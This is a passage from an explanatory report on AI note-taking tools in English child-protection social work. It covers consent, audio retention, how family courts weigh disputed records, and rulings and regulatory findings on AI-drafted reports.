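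Bedford and Cornwall tell people that refusing will not affect their care. Nottinghamshire warns that objecting may mean a longer wait for reports or outcomes from the meeting. The warning may be accurate, since typing takes time, but it puts pressure on a parent whose contact with her child depends on the next report. One of the scripts Beam offers social workers has a similar effect, because the social worker asks permission to record "so we don't have any delays getting you the support you need".

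A parent can still have a real choice, because the social worker can take handwritten notes instead and refusing the tool does not stop the visit. The choice would be freer if the social worker asked by text beforehand, so that the parent could take advice, and if the council told staff not to treat a refusal as evidence about parenting. Where there may be domestic abuse, the social worker would also need to ask each adult separately, because a woman whose partner has just said "we don't mind" cannot easily disagree.

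Parents also need to know what they are agreeing to. None of Beam's three suggested ways of asking permission mentions AI, and one compares the tool to a minute taker. Cornwall's consent statement, which the social worker reads aloud, says the tool may "record and summarise this conversation" but does not mention AI or the 30-day limit. The council's full notice covers both. Bedford's notice warns residents that the draft summaries "may contain inaccuracies".

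Other people in the home complicate this further, because a grandmother may arrive halfway through or a child may start talking from the next room. A parent would normally decide for a toddler, but an older child who understands what recording involves may be able to decide for himself. None of the eight councils explains in its notice how staff should ask a child, or what happens if a child wants to be recorded and a parent does not.

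Whether a parent should refuse depends partly on how long the council keeps the audio. If it keeps the recording until any dispute is over, agreeing may be her best protection against a false note, whether a person or the AI wrote it. If it deletes the recording after 30 days, she risks AI errors and soon loses the recording that could prove them. A careful solicitor might advise her to agree on condition that the council gives her a copy or keeps the audio until she has checked the note, but none of the eight notices offers those terms.

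## How does a court decide when a parent disputes the record?

A judge treats a disputed line in a social worker's record like any other disputed fact. The council has to prove it, and the judge weighs the record against the rest of the evidence. This protects a parent who denies a remark, but less so when the record looks reliable and nothing survives to check it against.

### What the council has to prove

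The House of Lords settled the standard of proof in *Re B* in June 2008. Baroness Hale described it as the "simple balance of probabilities, neither more nor less", according to Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008). The council must show that its allegation is more likely than not to be true, however serious the allegation or its consequences. The Supreme Court has since called this settled law. A judge can therefore find that a mother spoke of suicide, and rely on that finding when deciding to remove her child, even if the evidence would be far too weak to convict her of a crime.

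The judge also has to decide whether a disputed event happened. Lord Hoffmann said in *In re B (Children) (Care Proceedings: Standard of Proof)* that there is "no room for a finding that it might have happened". If the judge remains in doubt, the side with the burden of proof loses the point, and the court proceeds as if the event did not happen. Local Government Lawyer's *Judge rejects application by council for declaration* describes a case from December 2025 in which a London borough asked Judge Willans to find that a woman was not the biological mother of two children. He had "real, not fanciful doubts" about the matter, but he refused because the council had not proved its case.

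Much of a council's case record is hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court that someone relies on to prove what it says. Under *The Children (Admissibility of Hearsay Evidence) Order 1993*, courts can admit hearsay about a child's upbringing, maintenance or welfare, and the judge then decides how much weight to give it. The Civil Evidence Act 1995 lists factors to consider when deciding weight, including whether the party could have called the person who made the statement as a witness, how soon after the event that person made it, whether it was relayed through several people, and whether anyone had a motive to misrepresent the facts. The Family Justice Council's *Covert recordings in family law proceedings concerning children* (2025) calls this list a useful framework even where the Act does not strictly apply.

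The list suits human note-takers better than AI tools. A tool's summary would look like good evidence because it is drafted soon after the visit and the tool has no motive to mislead, but neither point has much to do with the mistakes that tools make. Nobody can call the tool as a witness, and the social worker who appears in its place can only say what she remembers.

In *Re A (A Child)*, Darlington council wanted a baby boy adopted but had relied too heavily on its own files. Sir James Munby (2015), then the most senior family judge in England and Wales, said that findings must rest on evidence and not on "suspicion or speculation". He noted that much of the material in councils' case records and chronologies is second- or third-hand hearsay. If a parent goes into the witness box and denies an allegation, he said, a council that cannot produce a first-hand witness may be in serious trouble.

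Munby also objected to allegations in the form "X reports that he did Y", because the council has to prove that the parent did Y. It must then explain why Y means that the child has suffered significant harm or is likely to. Munby called Darlington's case "a tottering edifice built on inadequate foundations" and sent the boy home to his father.

A council that relies on a mother's remark about suicide has to prove that she made it, that she meant it, and that her state of mind put her child at risk. A recording would probably settle whether she made the remark and might help the judge decide whether she meant it, but it would reveal much less about the risk to the child.

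### Getting hold of the notes

Councils used to resist disclosing social work records by claiming public interest immunity, which allows public bodies to withhold documents whose release would harm the public interest. Mr Justice Charles said that general claims of this kind "should now be consigned to history" (*In re R (Care: Disclosure)*, 2002). The children's guardian can also examine and copy council records, a right Mr Justice Wall considered in a later case (*Metropolitan Borough Council v JJ & Anor*, 2003).

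A council that wants to withhold information must apply formally to the court. In *Surrey County Council v Mother & Ors* (2026), the council said at a hearing that it had new safeguarding information but wanted to withhold it while it investigated. Judge George gave the council three days to make a formal application or hand the material over, and criticised its "ad hoc" approach. The council disclosed the material.

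If the note was drafted by AI, the parent's lawyer should ask for the first draft, the transcript and any log of edits, as well as the final version. These could show whether the disputed sentence came from the tool or the social worker, and how long the social worker spent on the draft before approving it. The lawyer can then ask her whether she remembers the parent saying this, whether the words are the parent's own, and what she did when she heard them.

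Community Care's *Judge blasts social worker's 'wholly inappropriate' record-keeping* quotes a 2002 ruling that professionals should keep "clear accurate, full and balanced notes" of relevant conversations with families. But judges do not automatically throw out evidence that falls short. In a 2006 appeal, Lord Justice Hughes rejected a barrister's argument that wholesale breaches of the guidelines for obtaining evidence had made it worthless. In a passage published by the National Archives, he said that a court has to weigh the evidence "warts and all" and decide whether it has any value.

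Even bad original notes can be useful. The family law blog suesspiciousminds quotes a judgment in a case where a social worker's handwritten notes turned up during the hearing. The seven pages were largely undated and partly illegible, and she had to translate them for the court. But they included a sketch of the family's living room, with a faint line marking the mother's path when she was said to have tripped and fallen on her child. Nobody had drawn a plan of the room for the court until then. A typed summary would probably have left out the sketch.

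Judges can also make the opposite mistake and accept a poor note too readily. 4PB's *[2013] EWCA Civ 1374*, an appeal summary from a barristers' chambers, reports that a judge who found that a father had sexually abused two girls was criticised for accepting a note containing several layers of hearsay without examining its faults closely enough. The family denied the event described in the note, and the social worker who took the telephone call had not given evidence.

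The closest parallel to a deleted recording is *A Local Authority v M & Ors* (2025), a Derby case in which Judge Chatterjee had to decide whether a father had grabbed his six-year-old son by the neck. Two social workers had gone to the school in April 2024, where one spoke to the boy and the other to his younger sister. Both made handwritten notes and typed them up. By the hearing, more than 13 months after the events, the handwritten notes no longer existed.

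The parents' lawyers argued that one worker had spent about an hour with the boy but typed only a brief entry, and that there was little record of what either worker had asked the children. The judge accepted that the entry was not word for word but found both workers reliable. One still remembered parts of the conversation vividly, and there was no sign that either had led the children.

After deciding that the children had made these statements, the judge still had to decide whether the statements were true. The judge considered medical evidence of bruising to the boy's neck, the children's filmed police interviews and the parents' evidence, and found that the father had assaulted him. The case shows that a court can resolve a dispute without the original record. But both workers had written their notes themselves, from what they had heard, and a court may have no comparable physical evidence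 when the dispute is over a remark about suicide.

### An invented dispute

On Tuesday 3 February 2026, a social worker called Priya visits Leanne, who has a four-year-old daughter, Ruby, and has been arguing with her partner, Dean. The tool's summary of the visit includes the sentence "Leanne disclosed that she has thought about ending her life." The council keeps audio for 30 days, so the recording is deleted on 5 March. A leaflet that Beam Notes provides for families gives 30 to 60 days as the normal retention period, but even 60 days would have kept the recording only until 4 April.

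On 20 April the council applies for a care order. In its threshold statement, it alleges that Leanne is suicidal and that Ruby is likely to suffer harm as a result. Leanne reads this for the first time and tells her solicitor she never said she was suicidal. The hearing begins on 19 October, 26 weeks after the application and more than eight months after the visit.

She may have said it and now be too frightened to admit it. She may have said "I keep thinking about ending it", meaning her relationship with Dean, and the language model may have got her meaning wrong. Or she may have said nothing like it, and the speech recogniser may have produced the sentence during a pause.

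If the council had kept the audio, the judge could listen to it. The dispute might not reach the judge, because whichever side was wrong would probably give way once the lawyers had heard the recording. If a passing lorry had drowned out the crucial words, the judge might remain unsure, and that doubt would count against the council. Even with a clear recording of Leanne talking about suicide, the council would still have to prove the risk to Ruby. The judge would want to know how recent and serious the thoughts were, and whether Leanne had sought help.

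A transcript without audio could help or harm Leanne's case. If it reads "I keep thinking about ending it, he's never here anyway", her barrister can use the council's own document to show that the summary is probably wrong. If it reads "I've thought about ending my life", she has to persuade the judge that a word-for-word record contains words she never spoke. The next line might help her, because a social worker would normally ask about a mother's mention of suicide. If Priya instead moves straight on to Ruby's nursery place, either she ignored a serious warning or nobody said the sentence. Any remaining doubt still counts against the council, but the judge may doubt the transcript less than they should.

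Now suppose only the summary survives, and Priya checked it at five o'clock on the day of the visit. She can tell the court that she read the sentence while the conversation was fresh and would have deleted it if it had been wrong. The judge can test this. If the log shows that she corrected the nursery's name and reworded another sentence, she evidently read the draft with some care. If she also rang Leanne's doctor that evening and told her manager, it is hard to believe that the remark was never made.

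A judge would probably find the remark proved, and would usually be right. But Priya could check the note honestly and still miss the misunderstanding about Dean, because she might remember the words "ending it" and accept the tool's version of what they meant. The burden of proof remains on the council, but in practice Leanne carries much of the risk, because she has to give the judge a reason to doubt a note that a professional checked within hours.

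The council's position is far weaker if Priya saved the summary unread and first read it properly in April, when she was writing her court statement. If all she knows about the remark comes from the summary, her evidence adds nothing to it, even though she was in the room in February and looks like the first-hand witness Munby wanted councils to produce. The judge should then find the allegation not proved unless something else supports it, such as an entry in Leanne's medical records or a message to her sister.

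That outcome depends on the court finding out that nobody checked the summary. The case record may show Priya's name and the same date whether or not she read it. If the system keeps no log and Leanne's barrister does not ask, Leanne could lose because everyone wrongly assumed the summary had been checked.

### Is deletion "a fatal flaw"?

Lefley's strongest argument concerns memory. By October, Priya may sincerely remember Leanne talking about suicide because she has read the tool's sentence several times. In *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) showed volunteers slides of a car at a road sign and later asked them a question that mentioned a sign. When the question named the right sign, 75% could later pick out the slide they had seen, compared with 41% when it named the wrong one. Under cross-examination, Priya may therefore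 give a confident and honest answer that originated in the tool.

The way judges assess witnesses makes this worse. Chatterjee repeated the usual warning that demeanour is an uncertain guide and that consistency with documents made at the time matters more. This is sensible when the document is independent of the witness's memory. If Priya's memory comes from the summary, her evidence will match it perfectly, but the match will prove very little. The same is true of the chronology, the assessment and any expert report that copied the sentence.

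The burden of proof may also protect Leanne less than it seems to. Suppose social workers use a tool on 10,000 visits. Parents really mention suicidal thoughts on 200 of them, and on another two the tool invents the remark and nobody catches it. If one in ten of the parents who made the remark later denies it, there will be 20 false denials. If both of the other parents deny it too, there will be two true ones. The share of denials that are true is:

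2 ÷ (20 + 2) ≈ 9%

Suppose 22 parents each deny a remark recorded in a social worker's note, and the AI tool invented the remark in two of those cases. A judge who knew nothing else about the cases would apply the balance of probabilities correctly by believing the note every time, yet she would be wrong twice. If the tool had invented the remark in 30 cases and the other 20 notes were accurate, 60% of the denials would be true and she should believe the parents instead. These numbers are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones. The example shows that when a tool is usually right, a parent whose record is wrong needs evidence about her own visit, and the best of that evidence may have been deleted.

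Family courts have always had to decide what people said in conversations that nobody recorded, and judges already allow for bad notes. In a 2014 case that Chatterjee quotes, Mr Justice Peter Jackson listed possible reasons why accounts differ, including a "mistake in the record-keeping" by the person who heard them. He also described "story-creep", in which people smooth out their accounts as their memories fade. Courts are used to language barriers too. In a 2026 judgment available on Open Court Data, the judge had to weigh two parents' fallible memories against records others had made in English, which was neither parent's first language.

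The court also must not fill a gap in the evidence with guesswork. Child Protection Resource, a legal website, says that "the parents have to prove nothing". A council that deletes the recording and has little other evidence may lose on that point, so it has a reason to keep better evidence. This gives Leanne some protection, but it gives Ruby less if her mother really was suicidal.

A single remark also seldom decides a whole case. In *Cheshire West and Chester Council v C & Ors* (2025), the council failed to prove that a man had sexually abused a girl, but the judge still found the threshold met for her on other findings. For a boy in the same case, however, everyone accepted that he would stay with his aunt and uncle if the council proved the allegation, and begin moving back to his father if not. A disputed remark could be just as decisive when there is little other evidence.

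Lefley's description, "potentially a fatal flaw", is right for a limited group of cases in which the outcome depends on a remark, the summary is its only source, and neither the social worker's memory nor her later actions can confirm it. In most other cases, deletion makes the judge's task harder and mistakes more likely, but the court can still do its job.

### The liar's dividend

Two American law professors, Chesney and Citron (2019), used the phrase "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes*, an article about realistic fake video. They argued that as people learn how easily video can be faked, genuine video becomes easier to dismiss. Lefley applies the idea to parents who falsely dispute a care record.

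She gives no example of a parent doing this in a family case, and neither does Legal Futures. The nearest experimental evidence comes from politics. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the tactic on more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely called a scandal story misinformation won back some support when people had read the story as text, but generally not when they had seen it on video. If judges reacted in the same way, parents would gain more from disputing a summary than a recording. But the participants did not hear the politicians cross-examined, as a judge could with a parent.

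In the Derby case, the judge found that both parents had lied about whether the mother was in the car, and their poor credibility hurt them on other allegations. Judges must remember that people lie for many reasons, including shame and panic, and that one lie does not make the rest of a person's evidence false. Even so, a parent who falsely blames the software takes a considerable risk, because a text message that confirms the record could damage their credibility on other issues too.

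Parents have always been able to say that a social worker misheard or made something up. When the social worker has used an AI tool, parents can say the tool made the mistake, which is more plausible and doesn't require them to accuse anyone of lying. That could help an honest parent as much as a dishonest one. A social worker who exaggerated a remark could also blame the tool once the draft and the audio were gone.

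The bigger danger may be that judges hear the excuse so often that they stop taking it seriously. They would then dismiss Leanne's objection because other parents had lied. A recording would protect her from that, and Ruby from a parent who was lying.

### When the parent has the only recording

If Leanne's phone was recording in her pocket, she may have the only surviving audio of the visit. The Family Justice Council published its guidance on covert recordings in May 2025 after the Court of Appeal asked for it. According to the guidance, some parents record social workers because they have struggled to get mistakes in the notes corrected.

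Some of these recordings have changed the course of a case. In *Re F* (2016), the judge concluded from a recording of a meeting between a mother and a psychologist that the psychologist's report had significantly misquoted her. In a 2015 Medway case, the local authority relied on a foster carer's complaints about the mother of the baby in her care. The mother, who had a learning disability, had secretly recorded the carer being hostile and racially abusive towards her. The court admitted the recordings very late, and they destroyed the carer's credibility. Community Care's *Council to investigate social worker criticised by judge in care proceedings* describes another case, in which a judge found that a recording did not support a claim that a father had been aggressive at a contact meeting.

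A parent has no automatic right to play a recording in court. Leanne's solicitor would normally apply for permission, explaining how and why Leanne made the recording, whether anyone had edited it and what it would prove. Leanne should apply early and keep the whole original file. The judge may order a transcript and can exclude the recording even if it is admissible. A court does not automatically exclude a recording because it was made unlawfully, but data protection law may apply to one made at home with a social worker present.

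The council might argue that Leanne had edited the file or faked it with software that imitates voices. An expert could examine the timestamps, the background noise and the file's hidden data, but someone would have to pay, possibly legal aid. The Family Justice Council says the court should not admit a recording as proof of what people said if nobody can establish that it is authentic. The liar's dividend can therefore work against a parent too. Judges are also wary because a person who knows about the recording can steer the conversation.

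Recording can damage the parent's case, particularly if she records her child. The guidance says that secretly recording children rarely, if ever, produces useful evidence and may make a judge doubt the parent's ability to meet their emotional needs. In *M v F* (2016), a father who had secretly recorded his daughter had to pay £1,500 for transcripts and £9,240 towards the mother's costs. The judge said the recordings had not produced "a single piece of useful information". Leanne meant to record Priya, but Ruby may have been playing in the same room.

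Relying on covert recording is also unfair, because it helps only parents who were suspicious enough of their social worker to start recording before anything went wrong. Cafcass, which employs most children's guardians in England, tells its staff that there is no legal reason a parent should not record their own interview, unless the court directs otherwise. Nagalro, the professional association for guardians and independent social workers, suggests that the practitioner could make the recording and give the parent an identical copy.

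The Family Justice Council says that accuracy sometimes matters so much that a recording would help everyone, such as when a parent explains how a child suffered significant injuries, but it does not want agencies to record every meeting by default. A conversation in which a mother may have said that she wants to die seems to be another such case, though a social worker will rarely know beforehand that the subject will come up.

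## What have courts and regulators said about AI in social work evidence?

The most relevant English judgment is *Cornwall County Council v M* (2026), in which a judge saw no significant issue with an independent social worker using Microsoft Copilot to transcribe her conversations. However, her later reports contained what appeared to be Copilot's comments on its own drafts. An Australian privacy regulator was much stricter in 2024, after a child protection worker used ChatGPT on a court report. In England and Wales, most of the rules and proposals on AI in evidence concern expert witnesses and lawyers. Council social workers supply far more of the evidence in care cases, but they have no specific duty to tell the court if AI drafted their notes.

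### Copilot in the Cornwall reports

This was the Truro case in which a father facing deportation wanted relatives abroad to bring up his three children. By September 2026 the children were living apart. The Transparency Project reports that the eldest was doing well in long-term foster care. The middle child, the most traumatised, was in a residential home while professionals arranged therapy for him. The youngest, aged five, had not directly suffered the extreme violence and was about to move to a long-term foster home.

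The independent social worker wrote five parenting and kinship assessments, including addenda. A kinship assessment considers whether a relative could bring up a child, so her work was directly relevant to what the father wanted. Courts usually give an independent social worker's conclusions considerable weight compared with those of council and Cafcass social workers, but commissioning one adds delay and expense.

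Her first assessment did not mention AI. In the second, responding to questions, she said she had used Copilot in a limited way and not for her professional analysis. She said she had reviewed her reports and took full responsibility for them. Later reports nevertheless included comments of the kind a chatbot adds when asked for a redraft. One comment described the new version as "about half the length" and "more likely to withstand cross-examination". Another praised wording that kept "the tone balanced and analytical" while highlighting changes since the earlier assessment.

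The Transparency Project infers that she had not reviewed these reports before submitting them. That seems right, since anyone reading the page would have deleted the comments. The comments are also evidence of what she had asked Copilot to do. A draft might say, "The aunt is warm with the youngest boy and has raised four children, but has never looked after a child who has suffered violence." A version half as long might say, "The aunt is experienced but untested with traumatised children." The shorter version is arguably fair, but it omits the aunt's warmth, which a judge might have thought important.

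The comments don't prove that Copilot did her analysis. She may have formed every opinion herself and then asked Copilot for a shorter version. Her instructions to Copilot and her earlier drafts would show what it changed.

Judge Flexman, sitting as a High Court judge, began with the duties of an expert. Paragraph 9.1(c) of Practice Direction 25B requires an expert's report in a family case to state who carried out any test, examination or interview used for the report, and whether the expert supervised it. The judge said this duty to account for other people's involvement could also apply to AI.

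Extending the disclosure requirement to software makes sense. If an assistant interviews a grandmother, the expert must disclose this, and a barrister can then ask how the assistant conducted the interview. A barrister would have similar questions about software that condensed the interview. But the wording "could apply" leaves many questions unanswered, including how much detail the expert must give and whether using software to correct spelling counts.

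A judge who doubts an expert's report can give it less weight or direct a fresh assessment, though a fresh assessment would make the children wait longer. In this case the court also had reports from the council, the guardian and a psychologist, and the judge mentioned no difficulties with those.

### Paragraph 34 and JUSTICE's concern

In paragraph 34, Judge Flexman wrote that he saw "no significant issue" with the expert's use of Copilot to transcribe her conversations and help with grammar and spelling. He called Copilot "a closed secure AI tool" and said there was no risk of publication. He thought using it to improve language and presentation was low risk and seemed to fall within acceptable practice.

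Councils will probably quote this paragraph when someone challenges their own tools, and it helps them because it shows that a family judge may accept AI transcription as an ordinary working method. The expert had also told the court about Copilot and could answer questions about how she had used it.

But the judge's reasons concern confidentiality and presentation. A closed system should keep a family's words confidential, but it can still transcribe them incorrectly. The Transparency Project does not describe any dispute in the case about what anyone said in a recorded conversation, so the judge may have had no reason to consider invented sentences or deleted audio.

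Lefley's warning applies to cases with such a dispute. Her view and the judge's are compatible, because transcription can be acceptable as a routine practice and still leave a court without enough evidence when a parent denies a remark. Paragraph 34 covers transcribing conversations and tidying language, but the tools councils use also draft summaries. A council that cited the paragraph to defend a disputed summary would be applying it beyond what it covers.

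Another family case from 2026 shows how hard it can be to find out what a tool did. *AI in the family courts*, a post by a family lawyer who blogs as julia507, describes *M v F*, in which a witness had used AI to help prepare a statement. Lawyers questioned the witness at length about the process, but the judge still wasn't entirely clear about it afterwards. The blogger concludes that "if you can't explain how something was made, you can't properly test it". The post relies on another lawyer's commentary, so the details may need correcting.

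A council social worker who taps "record" might find it even harder to explain than someone who typed their own request into a chatbot, because the social worker may never have seen the instructions that the council and the supplier gave the language model.

### ChatGPT in a Victorian court report

Around September 2023, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court. The state's privacy regulator, OVIC, published its findings a year later in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024).

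The case concerned a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. The court had already made interim orders removing the child from their care. The worker's report was meant to help the court decide whether the child needed protection and what kind of order to make.

The report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but elsewhere it presented the same doll as a strength because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys". The department later told OVIC that the report's overly positive wording played down the risk to the child.

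ChatGPT had apparently misrepresented the significance of a true fact, which is a different kind of error from the false report of suicidal thoughts. A check only for unsupported statements might have passed the sentence, since the child did have a doll. The error also favoured the parents. Discussion of AI records tends to focus on false allegations against parents, but a tool that makes a dangerous home sound better could lead to a child being left there.

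The worker's manager reviewed and approved the report, which then went to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, one of the department's lawyers read it and noticed the odd language and the weak risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted a replacement. OVIC found that the errors had not changed any decision about the child.

The lawyer could check the claim about the doll against the truth in the same document. A reader of an AI visit summary often lacks that advantage, because the summary may contain nothing that contradicts an invented remark. The worker and the manager had both missed the contradiction about the doll, even though it was in the document.

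The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the work look more professional, but denied entering personal information. Colleagues said the worker had shown them how to use it with clients' names. OVIC could not see what anyone had typed, because the department's logs recorded only visits to the website. OVIC concluded on the balance of probabilities that the worker had entered names and other details, and had therefore disclosed them to OpenAI without authority.

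The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100 of them. The signs included American spelling and unusually positive language. One document described a family home with "overflowing trash cans". Reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a document showed AI use or just poor work, so some of the 100 cases may not have involved ChatGPT. A worker who edited the output carefully would have left few signs. The department thought ChatGPT had not affected the assessment of risk as badly in any of the other cases, and OVIC agreed after looking at nine samples.

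Nearly 900 of the department's about 7,000 employees visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. Its chief information officer emailed them to ask how they were using such tools, and ten replied.

OVIC found that the department had seriously breached two privacy principles by failing to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and to protect it from disclosure. At the time of the incident, the department had general policies on privacy and technology, but no rules on generative AI and no technical block on its use. It had briefed managers on the risks and expected them to tell their teams.

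In September 2024 OVIC ordered the department to tell child protection staff not to use such tools for their work. The department also had to block 15 named products, including ChatGPT and Copilot, from November 2024 until 5 November 2026, and send OVIC four progress reports. Failing to comply would be a criminal offence. The department accepted that it had breached both principles but called the case an isolated incident. It also argued that OVIC had not found that any staff had used AI to generate content for sensitive work, but OVIC replied that it had. In October 2024 an opposition politician, Georgie Crozier, raised the ban with the state's Minister for Children, according to the Parliament of Victoria's *Child protection* (2024).

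The ban also covered Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version that organisations run within their own systems. In its reply, the department agreed that unchecked output from "even secure and sanctioned" AI, including its own Copilot, posed a significant risk to accuracy. Paragraph 34 of the Cornwall judgment does not address that risk.

There are good reasons not to copy the Victorian ban. The worker used a public chatbot without approval, whereas English councils buy transcription tools under contract and can control their settings. ChatGPT in 2023 was much weaker than current models, and a newer one might well have identified the doll's significance. OVIC accepted that better technology could change the risk and allowed the department to apply to have the ban relaxed, but said any application would need "the highest standards of verifiable evidence".

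### Experts and other witnesses

The judge in Cornwall also considered guidance for expert witnesses that the Academy of Experts, a professional body, published in January 2026. The guidance lists ways an expert might use AI, such as asking it to explain a technical concept. The Academy cannot make rules for the family court, but a judge who has read its guidance may ask an expert who ignored it to explain why.

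Civil cases, such as claims over contracts or injuries, may get more formal rules on AI. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, recommended a new practice direction on AI in court documents. The council's final report makes 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. They are not yet rules, and the committee that would adopt them has no power over family courts.

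The council would treat ordinary witnesses more strictly than experts. A witness of fact, who tells the court what they saw or heard, would have to declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statement. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the aim is to ensure that people give evidence in their own words. Experts could use AI for the substance of a report if they declared it and gave enough detail for others to test their evidence.

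The distinction is reasonable because an ordinary witness provides a memory, which a tool can contaminate, while an expert provides reasoning, which the other side can examine step by step if the expert discloses it. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026), published in Canadian Lawyer, reported that a judge had given experts an instruction in line with the council's recommendation.

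A council social worker falls partly into each category, because her statement both reports what a mother said and gives her professional opinion of the risk to the child. If family courts adopted the civil scheme, someone would have to decide whether she should make one declaration, the other or both.

They would also have to decide what "influenced" means. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' concern that even routine preparation and research could fall within the proposal. Priya, the invented social worker, might type her court statement without AI but copy in her tool's sentence from the case record, which says that Leanne had thought about ending her life. Priya could honestly believe that AI had played no part in her statement, even though its most important sentence came from the tool.

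The Civil Justice Council's working group said it was concerned with the result of using AI, not the tool itself, which suggests that Priya should not sign the declaration. But Whittaker's *Court documents and AI* reports that the group had treated transcription as an administrative use that needed no declaration in its February consultation. If that exemption also covered AI summaries, she could sign. A rule for family courts would need to separate summaries from transcripts, because a summary contains choices about meaning that a transcript does not.

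The Court of Appeal has recommended a similar inquiry into witnesses' use of AI in criminal cases, according to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI*.

### Lawyers and judges

The leading case on lawyers' use of AI is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), where the High Court dealt with lawyers who had cited non-existent cases. It said that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources. Those who don't may face sanctions ranging from public criticism to contempt proceedings. The court also said, in a passage that the Cornwall judge quoted, that the use of AI needed "an appropriate degree of oversight" and a regulatory framework.

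Family courts have since dealt with similar mistakes. In *Re A, B, C, D* (2026), a Family Court care case at Bournemouth, Recorder Howard gave judgment in March 2026 about a woman who had included unchecked citations in her written argument. She had offered paid legal work to the public, and the judge considered her failure to check the citations serious. According to Information Rights and Wrongs' *Erasure request in Children Act proceedings* (2026), she had referred herself to the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers.

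The Court of Appeal was gentler with a mother who had no lawyer and had relied on AI for her legal arguments. Lord Justice Baker called this "entirely understandable", as julia507 reports, but said everyone has a duty to make sure the cases they cite are genuine.

Most of these judgments concern invented law, which is easier to catch than invented facts. Anyone can check whether a case exists in a public database, but there is no public record of whether Leanne mentioned suicide in her kitchen. The council's lawyer must not knowingly mislead the court, but that duty is little help if the lawyer doesn't know that a tool wrote the sentence.

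Judges also use AI, and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* sets out the safeguards. In a 2026 care case, Judge Hesford used a secure tool built on Copilot to summarise her judgment in plain language for parents with learning difficulties. She disclosed this, and the lawyers found the summaries very useful. Anyone who doubted a summary could check it against the full judgment, but a summary of a home visit can rarely be checked against a full record.

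### Guidance for social workers

Social Work England's professional standards require social workers to keep clear, accurate and up-to-date records and to document how they reach decisions. A social worker can meet the accuracy requirement with a correct AI draft without mentioning the tool. Social workers in Wales have a separate regulator, Social Care Wales.

BASW has published practice guidance on generative AI, but it is a membership body and cannot strike a social worker off the register. The Department for Education's non-statutory guidance of November 2026 cannot create a rule about what a social worker must tell a court, but it can influence what councils buy and how they train staff, and a barrister could ask a social worker why she had not followed it.

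### Must a council social worker disclose the tool?

The duty that Judge Flexman applied to the independent social worker does not cover most social workers who give evidence. Under the Children and Families Act 2014, the rules on expert evidence do not apply to Cafcass guardians or to council staff giving evidence as part of their job in their own council's case. A council social worker who has used Beam Notes on 40 visits to a family therefore does not have to mention it, even though an independent social worker may have to account for using Copilot in a single report.

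A general rule in the family courts' practice direction on written evidence helps a little. A witness must distinguish what she knows herself from what she has learned elsewhere, and give the source of the latter. If Priya no longer remembers Leanne's remark and takes it from the case record, she should say so. A careful social worker would add that an AI tool drafted the record, but the practice direction does not expressly require this.

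If the sentence about Leanne appeared in several documents, the duties to disclose the use of AI would be roughly as follows:

| Document | Who is responsible for it | Must they mention the AI tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Note of the visit | Council social worker | No specific duty, but the note must be accurate |
| Statement for the court | Council social worker | No specific duty, but she must give the source of anything she does not know herself |
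| Threshold statement | Council's lawyer | No specific duty, but the lawyer must not mislead the court |
| Guardian's report | Cafcass guardian | No specific duty |
| Independent assessment | Independent social worker | Possibly, if she used AI herself, on the reasoning in Cornwall |

The independent social worker could fulfil her duty without revealing the problem with the note. She might write her own report without AI and still repeat the sentence from the council's file, because nothing in the file showed that a tool had drafted it.

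Judges may start to expect more openness than the rules require. In a 2026 dispute between two parents, a judge commented on Cafcass officers' use of undisclosed assessment tools in their reports, according to Harcourt Chambers' *Sam Elliott in M v F [2026] EWFC 187 (B)* (2026). The comparison is useful whether or not those tools involved AI, because a parent who doesn't know what method a professional used cannot easily challenge it, even if the professional is not an expert witness under the rules.

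The main argument against a duty to disclose AI use is that it might achieve little. If use of these tools keeps growing, a standard sentence about AI could soon appear in most court statements, and lawyers would stop noticing it. Social workers don't have to declare that they wrote a note from memory, although such notes contain mistakes too. A declaration might also lead a judge to distrust an accurate record or give a dishonest parent an excuse to dispute it.

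These are reasons to word a duty carefully, but they don't justify leaving it to chance whether a parent finds out. Leanne's lawyer would ask different questions about a sentence that a tool wrote, starting with whether the audio still exists. It usually won't if the lawyer only learns about the tool at the final hearing.

A duty to declare AI use that fell only on the person signing the court statement would also miss many AI-drafted notes, because she may be relying on colleagues' notes. Unless the case record labels AI drafts when staff save them, she may not know which notes to declare. The Victorian review shows that identifying AI drafts later from their writing style is unreliable.

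The Family Procedure Rule Committee makes the rules for family courts, and the President of the Family Division issues practice directions with the Lord Chancellor's agreement. Neither appears to have issued a rule on AI-drafted case notes. The current President, Sir Stephen Cobb, was one of the judges in an appeal who agreed with Lord Justice Baker that AI can help people prepare cases if they use it responsibly. The appeal concerned legal argument, and it is still unclear whether a social worker must say that a tool wrote her notes.

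## What safeguards have been proposed, and what would each achieve?

Most published proposals concern who should write the rules for AI transcription in social work, and few specify what a tool or a social worker should do differently. The practical options range from labelling AI-drafted notes to checking a sample of them against the audio. Each catches only some errors, and several work only while the council still has the recording.

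### Who has proposed what

JUSTICE proposes a discussion across the family justice system in which participants, including families, would set the standard. This would give parents a say they rarely get when councils buy software. But the proposal, as Legal Futures reports it, has no convenor or deadline, and councils are already buying the tools.

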